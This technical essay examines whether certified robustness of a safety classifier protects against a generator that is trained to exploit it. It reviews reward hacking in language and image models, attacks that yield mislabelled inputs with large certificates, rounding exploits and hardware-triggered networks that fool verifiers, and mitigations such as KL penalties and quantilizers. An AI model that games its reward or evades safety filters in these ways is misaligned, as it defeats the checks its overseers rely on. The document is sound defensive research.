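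None of the 800 random strings beat a good answer, so the share of random strings that do is below about 0.4 percent at 95 percent confidence. That bound applies only to strings drawn at random. The optimized strings are just as meaningless and share hardly any wording with a sensible reply, so both kinds would be about equally far from the anchors if distance were counted in changed words. Testing the reward model on random inputs far from the data can therefore miss failures on optimized inputs at the same distance. The attack's own outputs also looked harmless before training, when they averaged −18.15 and only about 1 percent of them beat the reference.

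Zhang and colleagues removed the KL divergence penalty that usually keeps a policy close to its starting point, and they designed the attack to move away from natural language. Their study therefore shows that such outputs exist and that an optimizer can reach them using only the scores, but not that ordinary training would produce them. A chatbot that starts from fluent text and is penalized for moving away from it would rarely sample such strings, and training can only reinforce outputs that are sampled.

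### An image generator trained against an image scorer

Ordinary training is enough to cause milder failures in image generators. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an openly available generator, to score higher on GenEval. GenEval uses an object detector to check whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right number, colour and position. Models not used in the training scored the quality of pictures made from a separate set of prompts.

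| Generator | GenEval (optimized) | DeQA (image quality) | ImageReward (human preference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Trained without a KL penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Trained with a KL penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |

Both trained generators get the same GenEval score, although one makes much worse pictures, so the optimized score gives no reason to prefer either. Liu and colleagues report that a KL penalty preserved quality at the same final score, though training took longer. In language models, Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect as stopping early, but they warned that this finding might depend heavily on the training settings. The value of limiting KL divergence therefore has to be checked for each system.

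Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) repeated the run without a penalty in *GRPO-Guard*. GenEval rose to 0.94, and the average of three quality scores fell to 84 percent of its starting value. When they trained the same generator against PickScore, a model of human preferences, the average rose to 116 percent, even though the pictures showed distorted bodies and nearly identical faces across samples. Liu and colleagues also saw variety collapse when they trained against PickScore without a penalty, and suggest that the quality scores did not reflect the problem because they overlap with PickScore. A judge that resembles the classifier can thus give high scores to outputs that people would reject at a glance.

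Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tested scorers for this kind of blind spot in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one with a visible fault such as a distorted object. HPS, a widely used model of human preferences, scored the clean picture higher in only 108 pairs (53 percent). Generators trained against HPS and three other reward settings all produced such faults. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) give the same explanation as Gao and colleagues, that training moves the pictures outside the region where the scorer is reliable.

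### No published test uses a certified classifier

None of the scorers in these experiments had a robustness certificate, so the results show how ordinary learned scorers behave under optimization. A certified classifier might behave better or worse. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a policy against a classifier with certified radii around its inputs and then checked the outputs with an independent judge.

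Research on certified reinforcement learning mostly certifies a policy's response to its inputs, not the reward function it optimizes. *CROP* (2021) certifies that a policy will choose the same action, or still collect a certain total reward, when someone slightly alters what it observes. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains policies to have larger certified radii of this kind. Both papers assume the reward function is correct.

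The nearest relative is a method by Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The training algorithm compares several replies to the same prompt and makes a reply more likely if its score is above the group's average. For reply $j$, let $A_j$ be the score minus that average, let $h_j$ be the list of features from which the reward model's last layer computes the score, and let $\bar h$ be the group's average feature list. The radius is

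$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert_2}.$$

A reply's radius is the smallest change to the weights of the scorer's last layer that could reverse the decision to reinforce that reply. The method gives less weight to replies with a small radius, and in most settings it achieved the best results according to a gold model. This radius measures changes to the scorer's weights, whereas an ordinary robustness certificate measures changes to the output being scored. As with an ordinary certificate, a large radius doesn't show that the decision is right.

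A certified classifier may help because, if its score changes slowly, tiny meaningless changes can't carry an unsafe picture over the threshold. The generator then has to make larger changes, which people are more likely to notice. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) altered photographs to raise the score of a chosen class, allowing changes of size 40. The altered photographs came to resemble that class when the classifier was smoothed, but not when it was an ordinary one. Changes of that size are far larger than the certified radii, so smoothing seems to improve the classifier's behaviour beyond those radii too. However, the paper only altered single photographs and did not train a generator.

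Other considerations suggest the opposite. The generator can still move far beyond the certified distances. Certified classifiers also tend to make more mistakes on ordinary pictures, which gives a policy more errors to exploit. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, policies optimized against weaker reward models did worse on the true reward.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

The experiment can use pictures of dogs as a harmless stand-in for unsafe pictures, with classifiers trained to accept only pictures without dogs. Many of the generator's prompts should ask for dogs, and the reward should combine the classifier's score with a second score for following the prompt. Without the second score, the generator could satisfy the classifier by drawing empty rooms, and the test would reveal little. This setup also resembles the company's situation, in which some users ask for harmful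 pictures and the company wants its generator to be helpful.

The same generator then trains against three classifiers in separate runs:

- a smoothed classifier with certificates at its anchors, of the kind that Cohen and colleagues showed to be practical for full-size photographs
- the same network, trained on the same noisy pictures but scoring each picture directly, with no vote over noisy copies and hence no certificate
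- an ordinary classifier, trained on fewer labels until its accuracy on clean pictures is no better than that of the smoothed one.

The uncertified network shows whether any benefit comes from the noisy training data alone. The ordinary classifier is matched on accuracy because a difference in plain accuracy could otherwise hide the effect of certification or be mistaken for it.

For the smoothed classifier, the reward has to be the share of noisy copies that the base network accepts. With a hundred copies per picture, the standard error of the estimated share is at most 0.05, which should be enough for training. Certificates require far larger samples, but the researchers need them only for the anchors and the pictures they later examine. They keep all three classifiers fixed throughout, because retraining them on their mistakes would test a different remedy.

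People judge the pictures without knowing which classifier each came from. If they label 1,000 accepted pictures at each of ten checkpoints, with three runs per classifier, the experiment needs 90,000 labels. When 2 percent of accepted pictures contain dogs, each measurement is accurate to within about 0.9 percentage points. The researchers should run everything with and without a KL penalty, and compare the classifiers at equal KL divergence and at equal acceptance rates.

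If the share of false accepts rises as quickly for the smoothed classifier as for the ordinary one of equal accuracy, certificates at the anchors give no practical protection against this kind of training. If it rises more slowly than for both of the other classifiers, smoothing improves the classifier's behaviour in regions that the certificates don't cover. That would be useful evidence about one generator and one amount of training, but not a guarantee. The researchers should also compute a certified radius at each falsely accepted output, to see whether a small radius there would have revealed the mistake.

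## Certifying each new output instead of the reference inputs

An engineer can compute a certificate at any picture, not only at an anchor. The company could therefore certify every picture as the generator produces it and reject those whose certified radius falls below a minimum. Every picture that reaches a user would then be the centre of its own certified ball, however far it is from the anchors. This requires one extra division per picture with a Lipschitz bound, while smoothing requires classifying thousands of noisy copies of each picture, which is slow but possible.

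Certifying each new output closes the coverage gap, but no person has confirmed that the classifier labels the new output correctly, as someone did for each anchor. The certificate proves only that the classifier gives the same label to everything nearby. The filter can still make outputs safer if a large radius is evidence that the label is correct.

### The radius rises with the score

For a classifier with a single score $s$, the Lipschitz radius of an accepted output is $(s-\tau)/L$. The threshold $\tau$ and the constant $L$ are the same for every output, so a minimum radius $r_0$ amounts to the rule

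$$s \ge \tau + L\,r_0.$$

For a smoothed classifier with two labels, the radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $p$ is the share of noisy copies that the base classifier accepts. The rule becomes

$$p \ge \Phi(r_0/\sigma).$$

In both cases, the filter is equivalent to raising the old threshold. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, note that the smoothing bounds hold for any network architecture and any input. Two pictures with the same $p$ have the same radius, even if one is harmless and the other is not.

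| Noisy copies accepted | Certified radius at $\sigma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.13 |
| 80% | 0.42 |
| 95% | 0.82 |
| 99% | 1.16 |
| 99.9% | 1.55 |

Suppose the company requires a radius of 1, so at least 97.7 percent of the noisy copies must pass. Early in training, the generator makes a harmful picture for which 80 percent pass, and the filter rejects it. But training rewards a higher share, so the generator gradually shifts to harmful pictures for which 99 percent pass. These have a radius of 1.16, so the filter accepts them. They are as harmful as before, and their radius is larger only because more of their noisy copies pass.

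There are two partial exceptions. In bound propagation, the radius also depends on how steeply the scores change around the input, so outputs with equal scores can have different radii. The radius also carries separate information if the generator trains against the base classifier's score while the filter uses the smoothed vote, but only while the filter's decisions stay out of training. Once rejected pictures earn no reward, training makes certified pictures more likely, and the radius becomes part of what the generator optimizes.

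### The filter works on ordinary data

On a fixed test set, the filter removes errors. Franco, Lorenz and colleagues (*Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*) used bound propagation to certify small traffic-sign classifiers, and counted how many correct and incorrect predictions kept a certificate as the required radius grew. Requiring a modest radius removed about 75 percent of the incorrect predictions and only about 11 percent of the correct ones. In a typical case, correct predictions fell from 90 to 80 per hundred inputs and incorrect ones from 8 to 2, so the share of errors among the remaining predictions dropped from about 8 percent to 2.4 percent. *RAT* (2025) also finds smaller robust radii at misclassified inputs, and reports that the radius identifies errors better than other common measures of confidence.

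These results depend on how the errors came about. On a test set, most mistakes are pictures near the decision boundary that happened to fall on the wrong side, so their radii are small. A policy in training moves towards whatever scores well, so its mistakes aren't accidental. Suppose training raises the scores of the wrongly accepted pictures until the filter removes 11 percent of them, the same share it removes of the good ones. Filtering then leaves the share of errors unchanged at about 8 percent.

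### Mislabelled pictures with large radii

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, showed that an optimizer can find wrong labels with large certificates. Their Shadow Attack starts from a natural picture $x$ and looks for a change $\delta$ that gives the picture a wrong label $\bar y$ and a large radius, while a person still sees the original content. It solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; -\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\bar y) - \lambda_c\,C(\delta) - \lambda_{tv}\,TV(\delta) - \lambda_s\,D(\delta).$$

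For smoothed classifiers, $\mathcal{L}$ is the base classifier's loss on the wrong label, averaged over 400 noisy copies. Reducing it makes more of the copies agree on the wrong label, and the certificate measures that agreement. The other terms keep the change inconspicuous. $C$ penalizes an overall shift in colour, $TV$ penalizes sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and $D$ penalizes changes that differ between the red, green and blue channels. The objective doesn't cap the $\ell_2$ size of the change, so the altered picture can leave the certified ball around the original without making the original's certificate false.

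The attacks targeted smoothed classifiers of the kind Cohen and colleagues introduced. On pictures the classifier labeled rather than abstaining, the full attack always succeeded, and a stricter version that only lightened or darkened pixels succeeded 98.5 percent of the time. The table gives the average certified radii.

| Pictures | Noise $\sigma$ | Natural pictures | Mislabelled pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
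| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.5$, a radius of 0.65 means that the classifier gave about 90 percent of the noisy copies the same wrong label. The natural pictures' average radius of 0.47 corresponds to about 83 percent agreement. A filter that selects for large radii would therefore select the mislabelled pictures over the natural ones.

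Ghiasi and colleagues write in their summary that the mislabelled pictures had larger average radii across the various models and noise levels. Their figures support this for CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the mislabelled pictures had clearly smaller radii at two of the three noise levels. One possible reason is that the ImageNet attack tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes for each picture, to save computing time, and may have missed the easiest ones. *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, by Vo, Haq and colleagues, revisits the question with a newer attack. According to its abstract, imperceptible changes to ImageNet pictures can produce a wrong label with a larger radius than the source class has.

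It would be risky to assume that manipulated inputs will have smaller radii. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept that such inputs may tend to have smaller radii because they lie near decision boundaries, but call this a heuristic with no theoretical backing. They argue that only a missing certificate gives reliable information. A company can therefore reject uncertified pictures, as long as it doesn't treat the rest as verified.

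Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked classifiers certified by bound propagation, where the radius isn't a simple function of the score. On CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, the larger networks correctly labelled and certified about 29 percent of natural pictures, and certified wrong labels for about 33 percent of the attack pictures. When the attack optimized only for a wrong label, its failure rate was roughly 50 percent higher. The large certificates therefore came from optimizing for them, and a generator has the same objective when the filter feeds into its reward.

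The attack follows the classifier's gradients directly, whereas reinforcement learning trains the generator using only the scores of sampled pictures, so the generator might take much longer to find such errors or miss them. But the attack has to keep each picture looking like a particular original, while the generator can produce any picture that satisfies the prompt.

Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, went further by using the certificates to guide the search. No picture within the certified radius of a correctly labelled picture can get a wrong label, so their attack skips that region and takes larger steps. An attack counts as successful only if the altered picture has a certificate of its own. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the attack succeeded on 91 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures and 63 percent of ImageNet pictures. The median change on ImageNet had an $\ell_2$ size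 of 1.14, less than one brightness step per value if spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel picture.

Cullen and colleagues recommend keeping certificates confidential, and class probabilities too, because anyone who knows $\sigma$ can reconstruct the certificates from them. The company can't follow this advice during training, because the generator's reward is the acceptance share, and the radius follows from it.

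### Certificates on unfamiliar inputs

A large radius can also mislead without any optimization. Franco and colleagues measured how well the radius separates right from wrong predictions as the pictures become less like the training data. For their best traffic-sign classifier, a correctly classified test picture had a larger radius than a misclassified one in about 88 percent of random pairings. After the pictures were randomly rescaled, the classifier's accuracy dropped from 91 to 39 percent, and the correctly classified picture had the larger radius in only 54 percent of pairings, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

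Much further from the data, large radii become the rule for ReLU networks. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each. Multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$, and $\alpha x$ eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There the margin between the winning class $k$ and a rival $t$ is

$$\alpha\,\langle v_k - v_t,\, x\rangle + (a_k - a_t),$$

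where $v_k$ and $v_t$ are the fixed weights for the two classes in that region and $a_k$ and $a_t$ are constants. The margin grows in proportion to $\alpha$ while the slope stays the same, so the radius grows too, as long as the ball remains inside the region. Franco and colleagues prove that almost every direction leads to certifiable inputs in this way. The theorem needs very large inputs, and pixel values between 0 and 1 rule those out.

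They therefore also tested ordinary pictures of unfamiliar things. One traffic-sign classifier had also been trained on unrelated photographs to make it less confident about them. Real signs had a larger radius than pictures from CIFAR-10, which contains no traffic signs, in only about 19 percent of pairings. Standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs separated the two sets almost perfectly on the same network. With other training methods, the familiar pictures tended to have larger radii, in 55 to 72 percent of pairings for traffic signs and 78 to 90 percent for handwritten digits. Franco and colleagues recommend using certificates together with a separate detector of unfamiliar inputs. This matters for the company because training moves the generator's pictures away from the classifier's training data.

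### Certified errors are wide

The filter does change which mistakes can reach a user. An ordinary network can wrongly accept one picture and reject almost everything around it, and an engineer who tests nearby pictures would never notice the error. If the filter requires a certified radius of at least $r_0$, the classifier must accept every picture within $r_0$ of each picture that gets through. If a delivered picture is harmful, and changes of up to $r_0$ don't alter what it shows, then all of those nearby pictures are false accepts too.

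The same property helped Cullen and colleagues make their alterations to pictures harder to notice. Once their attack has found a certified error, it can move the picture back towards the original by up to the certified radius without changing the wrong label.

With smoothing, the base classifier's errors extend further than the certified radius suggests. Noise of $\sigma = 0.5$ moves a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels a distance of about 194 (0.5 times the square root of 150,528). A false accept with a radius of 0.82 requires the base classifier to accept about 95 percent of the noisy copies at roughly that distance. If the base classifier makes a mistake on fewer than half of the noisy copies, the smoothed classifier doesn't make that mistake.

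Wide errors are easier to find, since a test picture anywhere in the ball reveals the mistake. How much this helps random testing depends on the fraction of the generator's pictures that fall in the ball. If the fraction is one in a thousand, 3,000 random samples will include at least one from the ball with a probability of about 95 percent. For photographs, the nearest-anchor distances suggest that a ball of radius 1 contains almost nothing besides near-copies of its centre, so width helps random testing very little. It helps more when the engineer can space the test points so that every possible output is close to one of them. Width also makes an error easier for the generator to learn, because training can reinforce only the errors that sampling finds.

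A certificate at an output also covers small changes made to the picture after the classifier has checked it. Saving a picture in an ordinary file rounds each value to one of 256 brightness levels, which moves the picture by about 0.44. If the certified radius is 0.82, the classifier must therefore give the saved file the same label. Compression that changes each value by 1 percent of the range moves the picture by 3.9, which is more than the certified radius of most ImageNet certificates.

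Certificates are just as useful for rejected pictures. If the classifier rejects a harmful picture with a certified radius of 0.82, nobody can get that picture accepted by altering it within that distance. This matters if users can edit a rejected picture and submit it again.

### Rounding errors in the computed radius

All of this assumes the computed radius is correct, but rounding can make it too large. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give the example of $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, which comes out as 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

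Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, looked for label changes inside certified balls, where there should be none. For neural networks, they altered a picture of a handwritten digit in tiny steps until its label changed, measured the distance, and checked whether a verifier would certify that same distance. One verifier certified 1,531 of 9,671 such distances (16 percent) for an ordinarily trained network. Another, β-CROWN, certified 53 of 2,078 for a very small network. Against smoothing, the attack succeeded on up to 21 percent of pictures, although the certificates allowed a failure probability of only 0.1 percent.

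These violations occur at the very edge of the ball, and some depend on rounding in the measured distance as well as in the radius. For linear classifiers of digits, the attack's highest success rate fell from 23 percent to 0.16 percent when Jin and colleagues replaced the measured distance with a guaranteed upper bound. Interval arithmetic is a sound remedy for rounding in the radius. It carries a lower and an upper bound through every step, and the certifier reports the lower bound on the radius. For randomly generated linear classifiers, this reduced the attack's success rate to zero. Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius isn't sound, because the rounding error depends on the data and the model and can exceed any margin chosen in advance.

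Lipschitz certificates usually leave more room because they underestimate the true distance to the boundary. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for violations in three ordinary image classifiers and found none around test pictures at the standard radii. Violations existed at radii of about 0.000002 and below. With 16-bit arithmetic, those radii rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009, which is still far smaller than a useful certified radius.

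The result changes if someone tampers with the weights. Murray added a very large constant inside each network and subtracted its effect at the output. In exact arithmetic the two nearly cancel and the certificates stay the same, but in practice small numbers are lost to rounding when combined with the large ones. The classifiers lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, and Murray's search refuted 0.25, 2.5 and 7.9 percent of the certificates for the three networks. Murray's certifier adds a bound on the rounding error to the usual test. It rejected every certificate that the search had refuted and takes milliseconds per image.

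Certifiers can also fail completely. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes an existing program that computed a Lipschitz constant of zero for a toy network with tiny weights. A constant of zero gives every input with a positive margin an unlimited certified radius.

Even a certifier that computes exactly may describe a different network from the one in use. Szász and colleagues point out that the order in which hardware adds numbers varies and affects the result. They built networks that behave normally in theory but switch to other behaviour when they detect a particular machine or precision, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks. A company that trains its own classifier has little reason to expect such hidden behaviour, but one that downloads a classifier should certify it on the hardware and at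 the precision it will use, with a method that accounts for rounding.

### Cheaper certificates with a statistical guarantee

Smoothing is expensive at this scale. At 2,000 runs of the network per picture, certifying a million training samples takes two billion runs. Zargarbashi and colleagues offer a cheaper method called ProxC, which replaces most of this work with one noisy copy and a threshold $\lambda$ on its score. The full certificate is necessary only during calibration:

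1. Collect a few hundred unlabelled pictures of the kind the classifier will meet, and run the full smoothing certificate on each.
2. Add noise once to every picture that failed to get a certificate, and count how many of these noisy copies score above $\lambda$. These are the potential false approvals.
3. Choose the lowest $\lambda$ for which this count, plus one, divided by the number of pictures plus one, is at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha) - r/\sigma)$.

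The company will tolerate an error rate of $\alpha$ and wants a radius of $r$. With $\alpha = 5$ percent and $\sigma = 0.5$, the limit in the last step is 2.7 percent for a radius of 0.14 and 0.4 percent for a radius of 0.5. With 500 calibration pictures, a qualifying threshold can give at most twelve false approvals for the smaller radius and one for the larger. For a radius of 0.75, the limit is 0.08 percent, and no threshold qualifies because even zero false approvals give 1/501, or 0.2 percent.

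On ImageNet at radius 0.14, ProxC certified 56 percent of images, compared with 70 percent for full smoothing. At radius 0.5, it certified 29 percent, compared with 55 percent for full smoothing. At radius 0.14, ProxC needed 51 runs of the network per image, 50 of them to choose the label.

The guarantee is weaker than a certificate in ways that matter when training a generator. It limits how often ProxC approves a picture whose label a small change has flipped, on average over future inputs. That average covers all inputs, so if ProxC approves 56 percent of them, a rate of 5 percent could mean that 9 percent of the approvals are wrong. In the experiment, the measured rate was 2.3 percent of all inputs.

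The guarantee also assumes that the unaltered inputs are exchangeable with the calibration pictures, which in practice means they come from the same source. An attacker may alter each input within the radius but may not choose which inputs arrive, a limit that Zargarbashi and colleagues state. A generator in training violates the exchangeability assumption because every update changes which pictures it produces. Training also tends to make pictures that score well under noise more common, and ProxC checks exactly that noisy score. Uncertifiable pictures that pass the threshold may therefore be rare in the calibration set but become common after a thousand updates.

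*RRISE* (2026) reduces computation in a similar way. A second model predicts the acceptance share in a single step, and the method subtracts a calibrated offset from each prediction before computing the radius. These offsets, called conformal offsets, normally rely on the same assumption about where the inputs come from.

When the inputs shift, Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest recalibrating on a few recent ones, which needs no labels. The company could use the generator's latest pictures. Recalibrating on 500 pictures at 2,000 runs each takes a million runs of the network, so it takes less computation than certifying every picture only if the generator produces more than about 500 pictures between recalibrations. Recalibration restores the limit on flipped labels for the generator as it is at that moment, but it doesn't limit harmful pictures that the classifier accepts consistently.

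## Limiting how far the policy can move from known outputs

Whatever the threshold of the certificate filter, training can move the generator towards harmful pictures that pass it. The company can instead leave the classifier as it is and restrict the generator. The classifier's errors on pictures far from the known outputs do little damage if the generator rarely produces such pictures.

### Staying inside the certified balls

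Under the strictest restriction, the company uses the nearest-anchor check to deliver a picture only if it lies within the certified radius of an anchor that people labelled safe and the classifier accepts. Every delivered picture is then safe, provided that no change within the radius can make a safe picture unsafe. Training can't get around this check, because passing depends on how close the picture is to such an anchor and not on its score.

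The gate also blocks nearly every output worth generating. It passes only near-copies of the ten thousand anchors, so the company would gain little over serving the anchors themselves. A chatbot behind this gate, for example, could only give approved replies with a word or two changed.

### Three bounds on false accepts

A milder restriction lets the generator produce anything, but limits how much more likely training can make any given output. Likelihood is compared with the base distribution $\pi_0$, the distribution of outputs from the copy saved before training. Let $B$ be the set of false accepts and $\delta$ their total probability under $\pi_0$. If $\delta$ is known to be one in a million, the limit determines how large a share of the trained policy's outputs can be false accepts.

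If no output's density ratio exceeds $C$, the answer takes one line:

$$\pi(B) = \sum_{y\in B}\pi(y) \;\le\; C\sum_{y\in B}\pi_0(y) = C\delta.$$

We need to know only the total probability of the outputs in $B$, not which outputs they are. With $C = 10$, at most one output in 100,000 is a false accept.

Best-of-$n$ sampling satisfies a bound of the same form. The kept output can only be a false accept if at least one of the $n$ samples was, which has probability at most $n\delta$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the full distribution for the case where no two outputs have the same score:

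$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n.$$

Here $F(y)$ is the probability that a sample from the base scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ is the probability that it scores strictly lower. The two differ by $\pi_0(y)$, and raising both to the $n$th power multiplies the difference by at most $n$. Best-of-$n therefore has a density ratio of at most $n$ for every output.

KL divergence gives a much weaker guarantee, because it limits only the average logarithm of the ratio. To see what it permits, sort all outputs into two groups, the false accepts and the rest. Merging outputs into groups never increases the KL divergence. If the trained policy produces false accepts with probability $p$ and has KL divergence at most $K$, then

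$$\mathrm{kl}(p,\delta) = p\log\frac{p}{\delta} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-\delta} \;\le\; K.$$

The largest possible $p$ is the one for which the left side equals $K$. The table gives the results for $\delta = 10^{-6}$.

| What the company knows about the policy | Largest possible share of false accepts |
|---|---|
| Density ratio at most 10 | 0.00001 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 0.001 |
| KL at most 0.0059 nats | 0.001 |
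| KL at most 0.1 nats | 0.012 |
| KL at most 1 nat | 0.095 |
| KL at most 5.9 nats | 0.48 |
| KL at most 10 nats | 0.76 |
| KL of 13.8 nats or more | 1 |

Best-of-1,000 has a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats. A policy with that divergence could produce up to 48 percent false accepts, but best-of-1,000 produces at most 0.1 percent. To reach 48 percent, a policy would have to make every false accept about 480,000 times more likely and roughly halve the probability of everything else. To guarantee the 0.1 percent limit from KL divergence alone, the company would have to keep the divergence below 0.006 nats, which would mean training had hardly changed the generator.

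These are worst cases. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the true reward often kept rising over several nats, but that reward is an average, which is little affected by rare, serious errors.

The usual formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, gives an upper bound on the divergence, as Beirami and colleagues prove, so the true value may be lower than 5.9 nats. The bound is nearly exact when no single output is likely to turn up twice among the $n$ samples. For a model with only two equally likely outputs, the divergence can't exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, however large $n$ gets. A chatbot that often gives the same stock refusal falls between these two cases.

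### Filters and quantilizers

A filter on an untrained generator also has a bounded density ratio. If it accepts a share $a$ of the base outputs and the company resamples until one passes, each accepted output becomes $1/a$ times more likely:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)}{a} \ \text{ if the filter accepts } y, \qquad \pi(y) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}.$$

False accepts then make up at most $\delta/a$ of the delivered outputs. For example, a certificate filter that accepts 20 percent of the untrained generator's pictures can make false accepts at most five times as common.

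Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is a decision rule based on this fact. It ranks the outputs of a base distribution by score and picks one at random from the top share $q$. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announcement of Taylor's work, describes it as a compromise between a human and a maximizer when the base distribution consists of actions a human might take. The density ratio is at most $1/q$, so a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ does at most ten times as much harm, on average, as the base distribution.

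The company can run a quantilizer on its generator without training. It draws 1,000 pictures, ranks them by classifier score and delivers one of the top 100 at random. The 1,000 pictures contain $1{,}000\,\delta$ false accepts on average, and each has at most a 1 in 100 chance of being delivered, so the risk of delivering a false accept is at most $10\delta$. In general, choosing at random from the top $m$ of $n$ pictures limits the risk to $n\delta/m$, and best-of-$n$ is the case $m = 1$.

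Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's two theorems. Suppose the score $U$ omits some costs, and these average at most $k$ under the base distribution. A quantilizer then achieves at least

$$\mathbb{E}[U] - \frac{k}{q},$$

where the average is over the quantilizer's own choices. Among all strategies with a density ratio of at most $1/q$, none has a better guarantee, because the quantilizer spends its whole allowance on the highest-scoring outputs. The theorem assumes that whatever the score omits can't be an unlimited benefit. Otherwise a few windfalls could hide a few disasters in the base average. A count of false accepts can't be negative, so the company's bound doesn't have this problem.

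Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. Agents trained by reinforcement learning exploited the flaws in all three. In a pinball game, for example, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could collect points indefinitely. Quantilizers trained on the highest-scoring human demonstrations did better than these agents on the true objective in every task. But only a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ in one task clearly beat plain imitation of all the demonstrations. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of those was pinball, the only task in which the theorem applied. These quantilizers were neural networks that approximated the top demonstrations, so the exact bound didn't cover them.

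The guarantee weakens quickly when a system makes many choices in a row. For a chatbot, a density ratio of 2 at every token can compound to about $10^{30}$ over 100 tokens, so the company should apply a quantilizer to whole replies. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions and gives an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

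### What a KL penalty guarantees

Most companies train with a KL penalty, which subtracts $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the average score, rather than quantilizing or limiting the density ratio. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what the penalty achieves when the score is the sum of a true value and an error. The answer depends on how quickly the probability of very large errors falls. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$.

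If the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target there is a policy whose average score exceeds it and whose KL divergence is as close to zero as one likes. The proof constructs it. Pick a high score $t$ and raise the probability of scoring above $t$ to $c/t$, leaving everything else in proportion. Each of these outputs contributes more than $t$, so the average rises by about $c$ or more. The price is roughly

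$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(\text{score}>t)}.$$

Suppose the base policy's score exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. With $c = 10$ and $t = 10{,}000$, one output in a thousand scores above $t$, the average rises by at least 10, and the KL divergence is about 0.02 nats. At $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ the divergence is about 0.0003 nats. If the probability were $e^{-t}$, the same gain would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold. When the errors make the scores heavy-tailed, a policy with such a small divergence has almost the same average true value as the base policy, since nearly all of its outputs are unchanged.

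Selecting outputs above a high score has a similar weakness. If the errors in the score are heavy-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has a much lighter tail, the average true value of the selected outputs falls back toward the base average as the threshold rises. A very selective quantilizer would then gain almost nothing, although its bound on harm would still hold.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value is itself light-tailed and has no ceiling, weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail without independence. In their counterexample, the true value is normal with standard deviation 1. Outputs with true values between −1 and 1 have errors of standard deviation 2, and the others have none. The highest scores then come almost entirely from outputs in that range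 with large positive errors, so selecting for the highest scores does not raise the true value.

Kwa and colleagues also examined the scores two public reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts. The distributions seemed mostly light-tailed, though one was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring token sequences found none worth exploiting. Using the best sequence 1 percent of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. Since Gao and colleagues nonetheless saw true reward decline, Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true value aren't independent in practice.

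A safety classifier whose score runs from 0 to 1 can't have heavy tails, and this helps more than one might expect. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective has a known form, which Beirami and colleagues state:

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,e^{s(y)/\beta}.$$

With scores between 0 and 1, the ideal trained generator's density ratio to the base generator is at most $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 148 for $\beta = 0.2$ but nearly 500 million for $\beta = 0.05$. The company can tighten this limit by giving a reward of 1 to pictures that pass the threshold and 0 to the rest. All accepted pictures then become more likely by the same factor, which can't exceed $1/a$ at any $\beta$, where $a$ is the fraction of the base generator's pictures that pass. If half of them pass, false accepts are at most twice as common under the ideal trained generator as under the base generator.

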